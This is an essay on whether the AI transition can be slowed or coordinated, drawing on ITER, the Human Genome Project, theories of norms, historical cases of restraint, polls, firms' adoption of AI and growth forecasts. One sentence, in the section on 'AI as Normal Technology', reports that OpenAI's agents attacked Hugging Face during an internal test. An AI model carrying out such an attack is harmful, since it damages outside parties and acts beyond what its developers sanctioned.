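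ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, has been much slower. The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed a joint fusion project to President Reagan in 1985, and the seven members signed the founding agreement in 2006. They expected to start the machine in 2016 but now plan to begin research with it in 2034. Each member makes some of the parts so that all of them gain experience, but parts from different countries have not always fitted together. Fusion is also exceptionally difficult, so the number of partners doesn't explain the whole delay.

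The Human Genome Project is the best evidence on how a rival affects the pace of a public project. It began in 1990 as a mainly American and British project to read all human DNA by 2005. In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced a company, soon named Celera, that would do it within three years. The public project then moved its finishing date up to 2003 and planned a rough draft by the end of 2001. In March 1999 it moved the draft up to spring 2000. Both sides announced drafts together in June 2000, and the public project finished in April 2003.

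Much faster sequencing machines, which became available to both sides at about the same time, contributed to this speed along with competition. The public project also gained time by publishing a draft with gaps and errors before the finished version. This was harmless because scientists could correct the genome later. A joint AI project that released an unfinished system in response to a rival might not get the chance to correct it.

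In Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson consider how merging projects would affect the speed of AI development. A single project could pool its members' computing power, so if three companies with equal resources merged, a training run that would take one of them a year might take four months. But Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be more bureaucratic, and fewer independent teams might mean fewer new ideas. The merged project would lose the whole gain if it used its computing power only a third as efficiently.

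The effect on rivalry with China is just as uncertain. A faster Western project might gain a longer lead, which would let it pause for safety work at the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own projects, stealing the Western models or blockading Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. A government that created the project to beat China might also find it politically harder to pause, however long its lead.

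Hadshar and Davidson think it very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad overall, but they lean against one. They expect China's response to cancel most of the benefits, and they worry more about the power a single project would give whoever controlled it. Competing companies can expose each other's misconduct and have to sell their best models to the public, whereas a monopoly could keep those models to itself. They call their paper a rough research note and do not estimate the size of any of these effects.

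A project that included China would remove the main rival. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* argues that most of the benefit would come from giving the project a monopoly on AGI and from preventing the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. Progress as slow as ITER's would be tolerable, and perhaps welcome, if the project had a monopoly, because no one outside it could overtake it. Otherwise, a single company could pressure it to move faster, as Celera did to the Human Genome Project's scientists.

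Governments would first have to set up the joint project, and rival companies could keep racing until they did. CERN took four years to go from Rabi's proposal to a convention in force. ITER took 21 years just to reach a signed agreement, including about eighteen months in which its members argued over whether to build the reactor in France or Japan.

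## Social norms for and against restraint

No worldwide treaty forbids cloning a human being, yet nobody is known to have done it. One reason is that a scientist who tried would expect colleagues to be horrified. Social norms can therefore produce restraint without the years of negotiation that ITER needed. But scientists and politicians also admire speed, which works against a slower transition.

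### How norms work and spread

In *The Grammar of Society* (2006), the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri separates two expectations behind a social norm. People expect that enough others follow it, and they expect that enough others think they should follow it too and may punish them if they don't. A researcher who tests her model only because she fears an accident isn't following a norm, since she would test it whatever her colleagues did.

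The two expectations can conflict. In an experiment that Bicchieri and Erte Xiao published in 2009, people dividing money were influenced more by what they thought others had done than by what they thought others approved of. If AI developers behave similarly, news that a rival has skipped its tests could undo the norm of testing even if everyone still approves of it.

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), by the political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink, describes how norms spread among states in three stages. In the first, emergence, campaigners try to persuade governments one by one. Once enough have agreed, a cascade begins, in which other governments join largely because they want to belong and be respected. In the last stage, internalisation, officials follow the norm without debating it, as few governments now debate whether women should vote.

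Finnemore and Sikkink estimated that a norm seldom starts to spread rapidly among states before about a third of them have adopted it. They stressed that some states matter more than others. By May 1997 about 60 governments supported a ban on anti-personnel mines, and that December more than 120 signed a treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not. A norm against racing would achieve little if the United States and China similarly stayed out, because most frontier developers are American or Chinese.

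### Norms that favour speed

Scientists expect one another to publish their results. In 2018 more than 3,000 AI researchers pledged to boycott a new journal, *Nature Machine Intelligence*, because it would charge readers. Publication helps followers catch up, so a company that pauses loses its lead sooner. The norm of publishing also hampered physicists who wanted to keep nuclear research from Germany. When Leo Szilard asked colleagues in early 1939 to withhold results on chain reactions, Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and American physicists did not organise effective secrecy until 1940.

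Frontier developers now follow this norm much less. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and training method, citing competition as well as safety. Companies that release their models' weights still partly follow it.

Being first also brings esteem. The sociologist Robert Merton showed in 1957 how often scientists, including Newton, had fought over who made a discovery first, and argued that science encourages this by honouring originality. How much esteem adds to the incentive to move fast in AI is hard to measure, because the company that gets there first also expects to earn more. Journals could give researchers credit without spreading their research. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, suggests that journals check results, announce that a paper exists and record who came first, but keep the details secret. She says Szilard and his colleagues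 arranged something similar.

National pride would have more influence on officials and voters. Scott Sagan argued in 1996 that France built its atomic bomb largely to restore its standing as a great power. Such pride makes a government care more about its position relative to a rival, and so less willing to accept a common limit. But Milner and Solstad argue in *Technological Change and the International System* that states also adopt new technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. Leaders' talk of winning an AI race could express either pride or fear, so it is weak evidence of pride.

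Many people in the technology industry believe strongly in progress. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that preventing AI that would have saved lives is a form of murder. An official who believes this will demand proof of danger before agreeing to any delay. Dotson (2015) treats "permissionless innovation", the idea that inventors should not need prior approval, as a cultural barrier to democratic control of technology.

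In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of respondents in China thought products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The real gap may be smaller, because Ipsos's online sample in China is more urban and educated than the country's population. Still, faith in progress is probably a weaker obstacle to restraint among American voters than among the people who fund American AI companies.

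Many people believe that technology cannot be stopped. The American Historical Association (2014) described the idea that inventions, rather than humans, drive change as widespread and hard to shake, although most research on the history of technology undermines it. The belief that technology cannot be stopped can be self-fulfilling, because a developer who is sure that somebody will build superintelligence anyway expects no restraint from others and so has no reason to show any. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) quotes the historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen, who write that even if technology does not drive history, it matters that influential people believe it does.

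### Norms that favour restraint

Scientists also expect caution of one another. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. Researchers largely complied, and the following year scientists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed on rules for resuming the work. Ethics committees enforce another norm of caution, to protect research participants. Grace estimates that complying with ethical and data-protection rules took more than half the effort of a harmless survey she ran.

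AI has a few norms of this kind. Developers expect one another to test models before release, and people who find a security flaw usually tell the company before the public. These norms make development more careful but not necessarily slower. July's staff statement showed developers that support for pacing was common among their colleagues, but a norm about pace is still at the first stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's model, in which advocates try to persuade others to adopt it.

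Grace thinks such norms could spread without any central agreement. For example, even people who find Victorian clothes beautiful almost never walk to work in them, because it would look odd. Other norms have few sincere supporters but survive because people fear being punished for not condemning those who break them. If building certain AI systems became shameful in this way, it could affect which jobs people take, what companies allow and which laws pass.

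### Dafoe on competitive selection

In *On Technological Determinism* (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe gives a reason to doubt that norms of restraint can last. Some technologies and practices make a society richer or stronger in war, and societies without them tend to lose wars, fall behind or copy their rivals. Over time, the practices that survive are mostly those that competition rewards, whatever people would have preferred. Dafoe calls this military-economic adaptationism.

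He does not claim that technology determines everything. He accepts that historians who study one laboratory or town in detail are right to see people making real choices. But competition narrows the choices across many societies over long periods.

A norm of restraint could still last if it required little sacrifice, if its followers had no strong rivals, or if it bound all the rivals equally. Matthijs Maas's *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) studies technologies that people delayed or abandoned, including firearms in Japan, which the Tokugawa shoguns restricted for about 250 years. Japan was mostly at peace and had no strong enemy nearby. Soon after American warships arrived in 1853, its rulers began to acquire modern weapons, much as Dafoe's theory would predict.

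How quickly a country falls behind through restraint depends on how much growth it gives up. Suppose restraint lowers its annual growth from 3 percent to 2 percent. A rival that started equal and kept growing at 3 percent would be 10 percent richer after ten years and would take about 70 years to become twice as rich as the cautious country. Countries could easily sustain a ten-year slowdown despite that gap. But if AI raised the rival's growth to 23 percent while the cautious country stayed at 3 percent, the rival would be almost six times as rich after ten years. Dafoe's argument is therefore a weak objection to a temporary slowdown at today's growth rates, but a strong one if AI brings the explosive growth that some people expect.

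### Was the technology tempting?

Lasting restraint is evidence against Dafoe's view only if someone gave up something valuable. AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which an actor could have expected substantial value from a technology but held back because of harm to others, which excludes technologies that were useless or mainly endangered their owners.

By that test, human reproductive cloning is a weak case, because the norm against it is real but nobody had much reason to break it. Scottish scientists needed 277 attempts to produce Dolly the sheep, so early attempts with people would probably have caused many miscarriages and deformities. Infertile couples already had other treatments. A state that cloned its best scientists would have to wait decades for an uncertain benefit.

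Grace thinks editing the genes of embryos could make a country more competitive, so it might tempt states more. Yet countries have barely pursued it, even though they have no explicit agreement against it. After He Jiankui edited the genes of babies, a Chinese court sent him to prison. This is good evidence that a norm can hold inside a rival power without a treaty, though here too the benefits would take a generation to arrive.

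The non-use of nuclear weapons is a harder test because states had already built them. Nina Tannenwald argues in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation cannot fully explain why the United States did not use them after 1945, even in wars against countries that had none. Notes of a March 1953 White House meeting during the Korean War record that President Eisenhower and his secretary of state agreed that the taboo on atomic weapons would have to be destroyed. Both men evidently felt constrained by the norm even though they disliked it.

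Tannenwald's cases, however, don't cleanly separate the norm from other reasons not to use nuclear weapons. In Korea and Vietnam, American leaders had a military reason to consider the bomb, but they also feared a wider war with China or the Soviet Union. In the Gulf War of 1991, they had less to fear from retaliation but could win without nuclear weapons. The taboo also applies only to use, and it did not stop the nuclear powers from accumulating about 70,000 warheads by the mid-1980s. A similar norm might keep AI out of launch decisions while companies and armies developed it as fast as they could.

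Giving up nuclear weapons altogether would be a closer parallel. By Maas's count, governments undertook or considered between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes and abandoned most of them. Nine states valued the weapons enough to keep them. But several of the countries that abandoned their programmes, including South Korea, had American protection as a partial substitute. Others lacked money or gave in to pressure from allies.

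Grace's list of restrained technologies includes some with obvious economic value. For about thirty years, American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that kills about 500,000 people a year worldwide. Grace also lists nuclear power, genetically modified food and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate). *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* adds human challenge trials, in which researchers infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Companies had a financial incentive to pursue several of these.

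These examples show that even rich countries forgo profitable technologies. They are weaker evidence of restraint between rivals, because countries did not all hold back. Germany closed its last nuclear power stations in 2023, while France kept its stations and China built many more. Britain deliberately infected volunteers with COVID-19 in 2021. *Muddling Along* also says that opposition has prevented even research on geoengineering, but this is too strong, because scientists have modelled it extensively and Britain has funded outdoor experiments.

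Military projects resemble the AI race more closely. Maas's examples include radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and a bomb proposed by Edward Teller that would have been 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Many of these would have been expensive or of little use, and Teller's bomb had no obvious military use. Maas admits that the reasons for abandoning such projects are hard to establish, and that some ended because of cost or infighting. But he points out that technologies nobody built leave few traces, so we probably underestimate how often people held back. In *No True Scotland*, he argues for counting a wide range of historical cases as evidence that societies have more technological paths open to them than we assume.

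Maas also explains why AI is a difficult case. Restraint seems to have been easier when a technology took a long time to develop, with an uncertain payoff and no profitable products along the way. It also helped if one institution controlled the work or the public found the technology repellent. AI companies can sell each new model, and several of them compete. They have much more to lose by stopping than an air force had when it gave up nuclear aircraft.

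In one respect, restraint is easier for AI than in most of these cases. Grace argues that if superintelligence would probably destroy its makers, building it is not tempting, and no deep economic force pushes anyone to do so. This holds only if the makers believe in the danger, and she accepts that they might not, or that they might value a chance at scientific success more than the distant future.

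### The tipping-point experiment

A small minority can sometimes change a norm that everyone else follows. In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018) tested how large that minority must be. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired players at random and showed both the same picture of a face. Each player typed a name for it, and both earned money if the names matched and lost money if they didn't. Players could see only their own results and did not know how large their group was. Every group soon settled on one name.

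The researchers then added people who had instructions to use a different name whatever happened. In five groups, these people made up at most 21 percent of the total, and they failed to establish the new name. On average, 6 percent of the ordinary players in those groups were using it at the end. In the other five groups, the minority was between 25 and 31 percent, and at least 72 percent of the ordinary players in each group adopted the new name. In one pair of groups, a single additional person made the difference between failure and success.

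The researchers' model explains the sudden change. Each player remembers about 12 past encounters and chooses the name that has worked best in them. If 25 percent of a large group always use the new name and everyone else uses the old one, there is about a 1.4 percent chance that at least 7 of a player's last 12 partners used the new name. With a minority of 15 percent, the chance is 0.07 percent. Each player who switches makes others more likely to follow, and above the tipping point, players switch to the new name faster than they return to the old one.

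Centola and colleagues warn that the 25 percent tipping point is not universal. In their model, it depends on how much people remember, and it rises a little if people are biased towards the old convention. Centola also says in Scientific American's *The 25% Revolution* that a minority of 24 percent sees little effect and may give up without knowing how close it is to tipping the group.

The result may not carry over to states because the players only wanted to match each other and did not care which name won. A state in a prisoner's dilemma does not become more willing to restrain itself when it sees others do so. The players also had equal influence, unlike states. A quarter of the United Nations' members is about 49 states, which could not slow the race if none of them had a frontier developer. The United States and China could slow it greatly by themselves.

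The experiment is more relevant to researchers in the same company or field, who want to fit in with their colleagues. Even among them, managers can reward one side, and people who believe in racing can be as committed as those who want to slow down.

### What the public wants

In opinion polls, majorities support slowing or restricting advanced AI. Roussel and colleagues report two of the American results below, from 2023 and October 2025. Gallup ran the other American poll with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, and YouGov ran the British one for the campaign group ControlAI.

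| Country and date | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | Support for a six-month pause in AI development | About 60% |
| Britain, January 2025 | Support for outlawing the development of "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% |
| United States, spring 2025 | Keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop it as fast as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for keeping the rules, 9% for speed |
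| United States, October 2025 | Whether superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or never be built | 64% for one or the other |

The October 2025 figure comes from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition and employs two of the seven people who wrote the paper. The paper doesn't give the exact question. It also says that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the result, but in that poll, from May 2023, 61 percent agreed that AI threatened humanity's future, which doesn't show what policy they wanted.

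Gallup's question is more informative because it mentions a trade-off, but Gallup did not ask whether people would accept slower development if China did not slow down. All four polls predate the incidents of July 2026, and none covers China.

Majority support may not become policy, partly because people may hide what they think. The economist Timur Kuran called this preference falsification in *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995). People weigh what they want against the consequences of saying so, and when some stay silent, speaking out becomes riskier for others.

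Suppose all ten members of a team privately want to slow down, but each will say so only after a certain number of others have. If those numbers are 0, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, the first person speaks and nobody follows. If one of the two people who needed 2 needs only 1, all ten eventually speak. Publicly expressed opinion can therefore seem fixed and then change quickly, as it did in Eastern Europe in 1989.

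Kuran's theory fits employees and officials better than voters. A researcher at an AI company may fear that speaking openly would hurt her career, but nobody is punished for telling a pollster that superintelligence should be delayed, and anyone can see from the published results how many people agree.

Low salience better explains voters' behaviour, since people may favour a policy without caring enough to vote on it. When Gallup asked Americans during 2025 to name the country's most important problem, hardly any mentioned technology. A politician who ignores a large but indifferent majority loses few votes, while one who opposes AI companies may lose donations and face well-funded opponents. This can last a long time, as it has with gun control. About nine in ten Americans supported background checks on all gun buyers in 2013, but a bill to extend the checks won only 54 of the 60 Senate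 votes it needed.

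## Slow adoption of AI by firms and public bodies

Few Americans call technology the country's most important problem, perhaps because AI has so far changed little about how most of them work. Companies and public bodies often take years to reorganise around a new technology. This slow adoption delays the technology's effect on the economy, but it may not delay its development or an agreement to control it.

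### From a capability to a changed workplace

Even if an AI model can read chest scans as accurately as a radiologist, a company still has to turn it into a product, and hospitals then have to reorganise their work around it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction between capability, deployment and the transformation of society. (AI models drafted most of this RAND report, and the researchers checked and revised it.) It cites a survey in which AI researchers' median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Part of this 69-year gap may come from the wording of the questions, which can shift such forecasts by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

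Reorganising is usually the slowest part of adopting AI. A hospital that wants a model to read scans has to connect it to patient records, which may cost more than the model does. Economists call this kind of spending complementary investment. A regulator may have to approve the model for medical use, and the hospital's insurer will want to know who pays if the model misses a tumour. Radiologists need training to spot the model's mistakes. If the model reads a scan in seconds but the patient still waits three weeks for a surgeon, the hospital also has to change its surgeons' schedules before patients benefit.

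Charities and aid agencies face similar obstacles. In *AI Adoption Across Mission-Driven Organizations* (Ali, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), 15 technology leaders and experts described how their organisations used AI. Individual staff used it for writing and analysis, but this rarely became shared practice because data sat in separate systems, few people had the expertise, and the organisations depended on outside suppliers. Inertia and ethical objections also slowed adoption. Eleven of the 15 worked for environmental organisations, so other kinds of charity may differ.

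### How factories adopted electricity

The economic historian Paul David used the electric motor to explain why computers had done so little for productivity by 1990. Edison introduced his lamp in 1879, and central power stations were running in New York and London by 1881. But in 1900, 3 percent of homes had electric light, and electric motors provided less than 5 percent of the power driving factory machinery, according to Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. David (1990) estimated that electric motors took roughly another two decades to supply half of that power. Devine (1983) put their share at about 78 percent in 1929, 45 years after a factory first used one.

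In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned all the machines through shafts and belts. According to History News Network, owners stacked the machines on several floors around the engine, and the belts all ran at the same speed. Many owners first replaced only the steam engine, using a large electric motor instead. Buteau notes in *New Technologies Take Time to Reach the Productivity Stats* that this brought almost no measurable gain in productivity. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then do without the heavy shafts, build on a single floor and arrange machines in the order of the work. They also had to change how they hired, trained and supervised people. American manufacturing productivity growth sped up markedly only after the First World War, as factories adopted this new system, according to David and Wright's *General Purpose Technologies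 and Surges in Productivity* (1999).

Some of the delay made good business sense, though an outsider might have mistaken it for inertia. Suppose an electric factory cost $100,000 to build and saved $6,000 a year compared with a steam factory. At 8 percent interest, an owner with a sound steam factory would pay $8,000 a year to save $6,000, so he would wait. Once the old building wore out, replacing it with another steam factory would cost, say, $60,000. The electric one would then cost only $40,000 more, or $3,200 a year in interest, so he would choose it.

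Firms could adopt AI faster than factories adopted electric power, because AI runs on computers they already own and they don't have to wait for old buildings to wear out. But they still have to discover by trial and error how to divide work between people and AI, as factory owners had to discover the production line. David (1989) warned that the parallel between computers and dynamos has many limitations if taken literally, and we can't predict from one case how many years AI adoption will take.

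### *AI as Normal Technology*

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor use David's case to argue that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish invention (new AI methods), innovation (products that use them), adoption (a person's or firm's decision to use a product) and diffusion (the wider spread of its use). Each has its own speed limit, so a sudden improvement in methods would not cause a sudden change in the economy.

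The limits on adoption are strictest where mistakes do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor examined about 50 uses of prediction software, such as estimating who will commit a crime, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't reveal. Epic's tool for detecting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, and in real use the prescription would often come too late to serve as a warning.

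Safety concerns also slow the learning of AI systems. The program AlphaZero became better than any human at chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improve through a similar loop, in which driving produces data that improves the technology, which then allows more driving. But this process took over two decades because companies could not safely put thousands of unproven cars on the road.

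Even harmless uses of AI spread slowly when people have to change their habits. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore doubt the common claim that AI is spreading faster than the personal computer did. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) makes that claim, citing at least 700 million weekly users. Both can be right, because someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts as a user but adds very little to the hours of use.

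A reply called *AI is Not Normal Technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor have since written, in a guide published by AI as Normal Technology, that the core of their thesis is its account of how AI and society affect each other, not any particular impact. The thesis is harder to test when stated this way, though it is also easier to accept.

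Narayanan and Kapoor think that AI's benefits and risks both come mainly from deployment, and that the speed of invention therefore matters little. Their argument has a more serious gap for anyone considering a coordinated transition, because AI can also do harm before it is deployed. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 during an internal test, and hospitals' and banks' caution about buying AI would not have prevented that. They also leave out military AI, although it's a large part of what states are competing over.

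### What firms had done with AI by 2026

The US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI to produce goods or services, and about 10 percent said yes in 2025. It then began asking about use in any business function, including marketing and accounts, and the figure rose to about 18 percent, mostly because the question had changed. On the broader question, the share rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to figures the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis published in August 2026. If that rate held, half of American firms would use AI in a little under five years. These figures are shares of firms, not workers, and most firms are small.

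Larger companies have adopted AI faster, but with little additional benefit so far. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* reports that 40 percent of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents, compared with 27 percent a year earlier. But the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 percent. AI may still be useful even where profits have not risen, because firms pay for reorganisation before they benefit from it, and competition may force them to pass the savings on to customers.

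AI helps most with single tasks. *AI and jobs*, a review of the evidence by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), reports productivity gains of 20 to 60 percent in controlled trials and 15 to 30 percent in field experiments. Gains were generally smaller still in studies of firms that had introduced AI on their own. More than 70 percent of the experiments used simple, well-defined tasks, which makes AI look more useful than it is. Traditional companies also often changed little about how they organised work.

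Software is a good place to look for larger effects, because programmers adopted AI early. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but releases of finished software by only 30 percent, with no matching rise in downloads, as MIT Sloan reported in September 2026. Someone still has to decide what to build, review the code and test it. If coding had taken a little over a third of the time needed to produce a release, making it 2.8 times as fast and changing nothing else would raise releases by 30 percent.

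Faster coding can also create work later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied open-source projects that adopted Cursor, an AI code editor. The projects produced code much faster at first, but the gain faded. Their code stayed more complex and set off more warnings in automated checks, and the researchers found that these problems contributed to the slowdown.

### Staff who don't wait for permission

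Official figures miss people who use AI without telling their employer. Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed managers at 27 Australian operators of energy, water and communications networks, which face strict security rules. All but one, which had blocked unapproved tools early, reported unapproved use. Some managers guessed that 80 or 90 percent of people were using such tools, including administrators with special access to computer systems. Unapproved use continued after employers provided approved tools.

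An organisation can therefore take on some of AI's risks, such as leaks of confidential data, while its approval process is still under way. But the staff mostly used public chatbots for office work. The managers interviewed reported no major incidents and gave no sign that anyone had let AI agents run safety-critical equipment. Institutional caution had failed to control how staff used chatbots, but it apparently still kept AI from running that equipment. The managers could report only the use they knew about, so there may have been more.

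### AI research inside a few companies

AI developers do not need to wait for hospitals or water companies to adopt AI before building better models. They can use their own models to do AI research, and each improvement can help them build the next model. In an interview that Rodriguez and Cox (2026) published, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project says the world would be much better off if AI companies automated other jobs first and their own last. His median estimate for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

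Some evidence suggests that this feedback has begun. Anthropic stated in *When AI builds itself* that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code the company merged into its systems in May 2026. Anthropic later reported that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February, although people still supervised the work and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, which is stronger evidence because METR is an outside evaluator.

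Other evidence suggests that people are still the bottleneck. OpenAI announced in September that it had built an "automated research intern", but more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its agents completed successfully still needed human help, according to Help Net Security. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the pattern in commercial software, where AI speeds up coding more than it speeds up delivery of the finished product.

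Progress had not clearly accelerated across the industry either. Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities rose by about 14 points a year from September 2024 to September 2026, with no obvious jump at the end. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that AI development already relies heavily on AI, and they expect its role to keep growing gradually. They add that progress in AI methods may be slowed because researchers crowd around popular ideas. AI could also be speeding up its own development without a visible acceleration in progress, if developers hold back their best models or if each advance is harder to find than the last.

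Sarma and colleagues think the most relevant early sign of a sudden acceleration is the share of AI research done by AI. They suggest that forecasters who expect slow progress should reconsider if AI systems come to do more than half of that research. Companies are in the best position to measure this share, but each may be reluctant to publish a figure that could attract regulators or help rivals, so measuring the danger is also a collective action problem.

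### When competition wears down caution

Slow adoption may not last once some organisations gain from AI. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that firms and governments serve people partly because they need them as workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. An organisation that replaces people with cheaper and better AI gains an advantage, and those that hold back lose customers, investors or power. If one insurer pays people $100 to check each claim and its rival does it with AI for $60, the first must follow, find customers who will pay for human judgement, or shrink. People could lose their influence over firms and governments in this way even if no AI system seizes power.

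How much rivals could gain is uncertain. RAND's *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* compares a world of autonomous AI agents with one in which AI remains a tool for people. Agents add an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, and the economy is about 3.6 times as large by 2045. The estimate assumes that researchers have solved the safety problem and that the transition costs little, but a government that believed it would expect to give up a great deal of growth by requiring human supervision.

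But competition doesn't always reward the companies that take the most risks. Narayanan and Kapoor compare American self-driving car companies and find that Waymo, the cautious one, did best. Cruise moved faster but fell behind after regulators revoked its licence, and Uber, which had a notoriously lax safety culture, had to sell its self-driving business. Regulators could punish a reckless company before it profited for long. Kulveit and colleagues' argument is stronger where no regulator can do this, as in competition between states.

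Most public bodies also have no competitor. A tax office that still uses paper forms doesn't lose taxpayers to a faster one. Armies do have rivals, but even they adopt new methods at different speeds. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz attributes these differences to how much an innovation costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it. Nuclear weapons were very expensive but didn't require a state to reorganise its whole army. Aircraft carriers were expensive too, and navies also had to change their tactics, training and promotions to use them, so few mastered them.

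On Horowitz's theory, military AI should spread unevenly. Many states can afford AI software, but using it fully may mean taking decisions away from officers who have spent their careers learning to make them. Forces that experiment a lot and have fewer fixed habits should adopt it sooner, even if they are poorer. Rivalry would then put pressure on every state but help only some of them to change. States that adapted badly would have more reason to want limits on military AI than those that adapted well.

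### Time without urgency

Slow adoption gives governments time to train inspectors, write standards and learn from small failures before whole industries depend on AI. It also means fewer businesses will object to limits on new models, because they aren't ready to use them. If most firms need five years to make good use of today's models, those firms would lose little from a one-year pause in training new ones. Kokotajlo believes that even if AI capabilities stopped improving now, AI would change the world over the next 20 years about as much as the internet did.

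The same delay can make the danger look distant. A minister who sees that four fifths of firms don't use AI may judge its progress by how widely it is used and reasonably put other problems first, even if a few companies are close to automating AI research. By the time unemployment or accidents made the matter urgent, developers might be too far ahead for a slow treaty process to catch up.

Slow adoption could also slow the development of AI by reducing developers' revenue. They have promised to spend enormous sums on computing power and need paying customers to cover the expense. If firms bought less than investors expect, developers would have to train fewer or smaller models. But lower revenue could also make them compete harder for the customers they have, which would make it more difficult to agree on a common pace.

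### Could output double every year in a slowdown?

Kokotajlo expects an agreed slowdown to feel very fast. In the scenario his team recommends, economic growth reaches about 85 percent a year by 2032–33, and countries then limit computing power to cap growth at one doubling a year. By 2036–37, only 8 percent of Americans have jobs. According to the AI Futures Project, world output grows roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, or about 70 percent a year.

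Economists who took part in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* pointed out that businesses take time to adopt new tools, and that power stations, data centres and robot factories take years to build. They also noted that no developed country has ever sustained double-digit growth. American output grew by about 19 percent in 1942, but the government was then turning the whole economy over to war. Some of the economists, however, thought rapid AI progress could have extreme effects on growth, including through catastrophe.

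A rich country's buildings, machines and other capital are worth about three years of its output. To double output in a year at that ratio, it would have to add capital worth three years of its starting output, which is about twice everything it would produce during the year. If it invested half of what it produced, its capital would have to be worth less than about nine months of output, instead of three years, for output to double, even if nothing wore out and needed replacing.

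AI could bring that ratio down. Robots could run factories day and night, and AI could design machines that are cheaper and quicker to build. Robots that built more robots would matter most, because they would remove the shortage of workers that limits growth today. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI and economic growth available through Epoch AI, therefore includes both feedback from AI research and the extra cost of expanding production quickly. On this reasoning, doubling every year is possible, but it requires an industrial base that doesn't exist yet, and the scenario allows only a few years to build it.

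Other forecasts by people who take AI seriously are far lower. In the most extreme scenario in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, GDP is 32 percent higher by 2030, although that scenario ends before the years of fastest growth in Kokotajlo's. A speaker in Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040* expects economists to call a forecast of 10 percent growth by 2035 insane, and people in AI to call it insanely low. The best reason not to dismiss Kokotajlo's forecast, given in the same podcast, is that AI has so far spread extraordinarily fast without meeting the expected obstacles. The profit and software figures from 2026 suggest otherwise, but they describe AI that still needs people to check and direct it, whereas the AI in his scenario matches top experts.

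Kokotajlo accepts that people would slow the transition even if AI systems thought a hundred times as fast as humans. He expects society to change at a speed somewhere between the AIs' and ours. If he has greatly overestimated growth, governments would have more time to adapt, and capping growth at one doubling a year would have no effect.

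## Whether an agreed path would hold

In the AI Futures Project's scenario, the limits on growth are part of an agreement that the United States and China would have to keep from 2029 until about 2040. No court could enforce it, so each government, under successive leaders, would have to keep concluding that it was better off inside the agreement than outside.

### Agreements that enforce themselves

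Scott Barrett's *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) analyzes when states will keep their agreements. The other members have to notice a breach while they can still respond, and their response has to leave the offender worse off than if it had complied. They must also be willing to respond, which is often the weak point, because punishing a country usually hurts those who punish it too.

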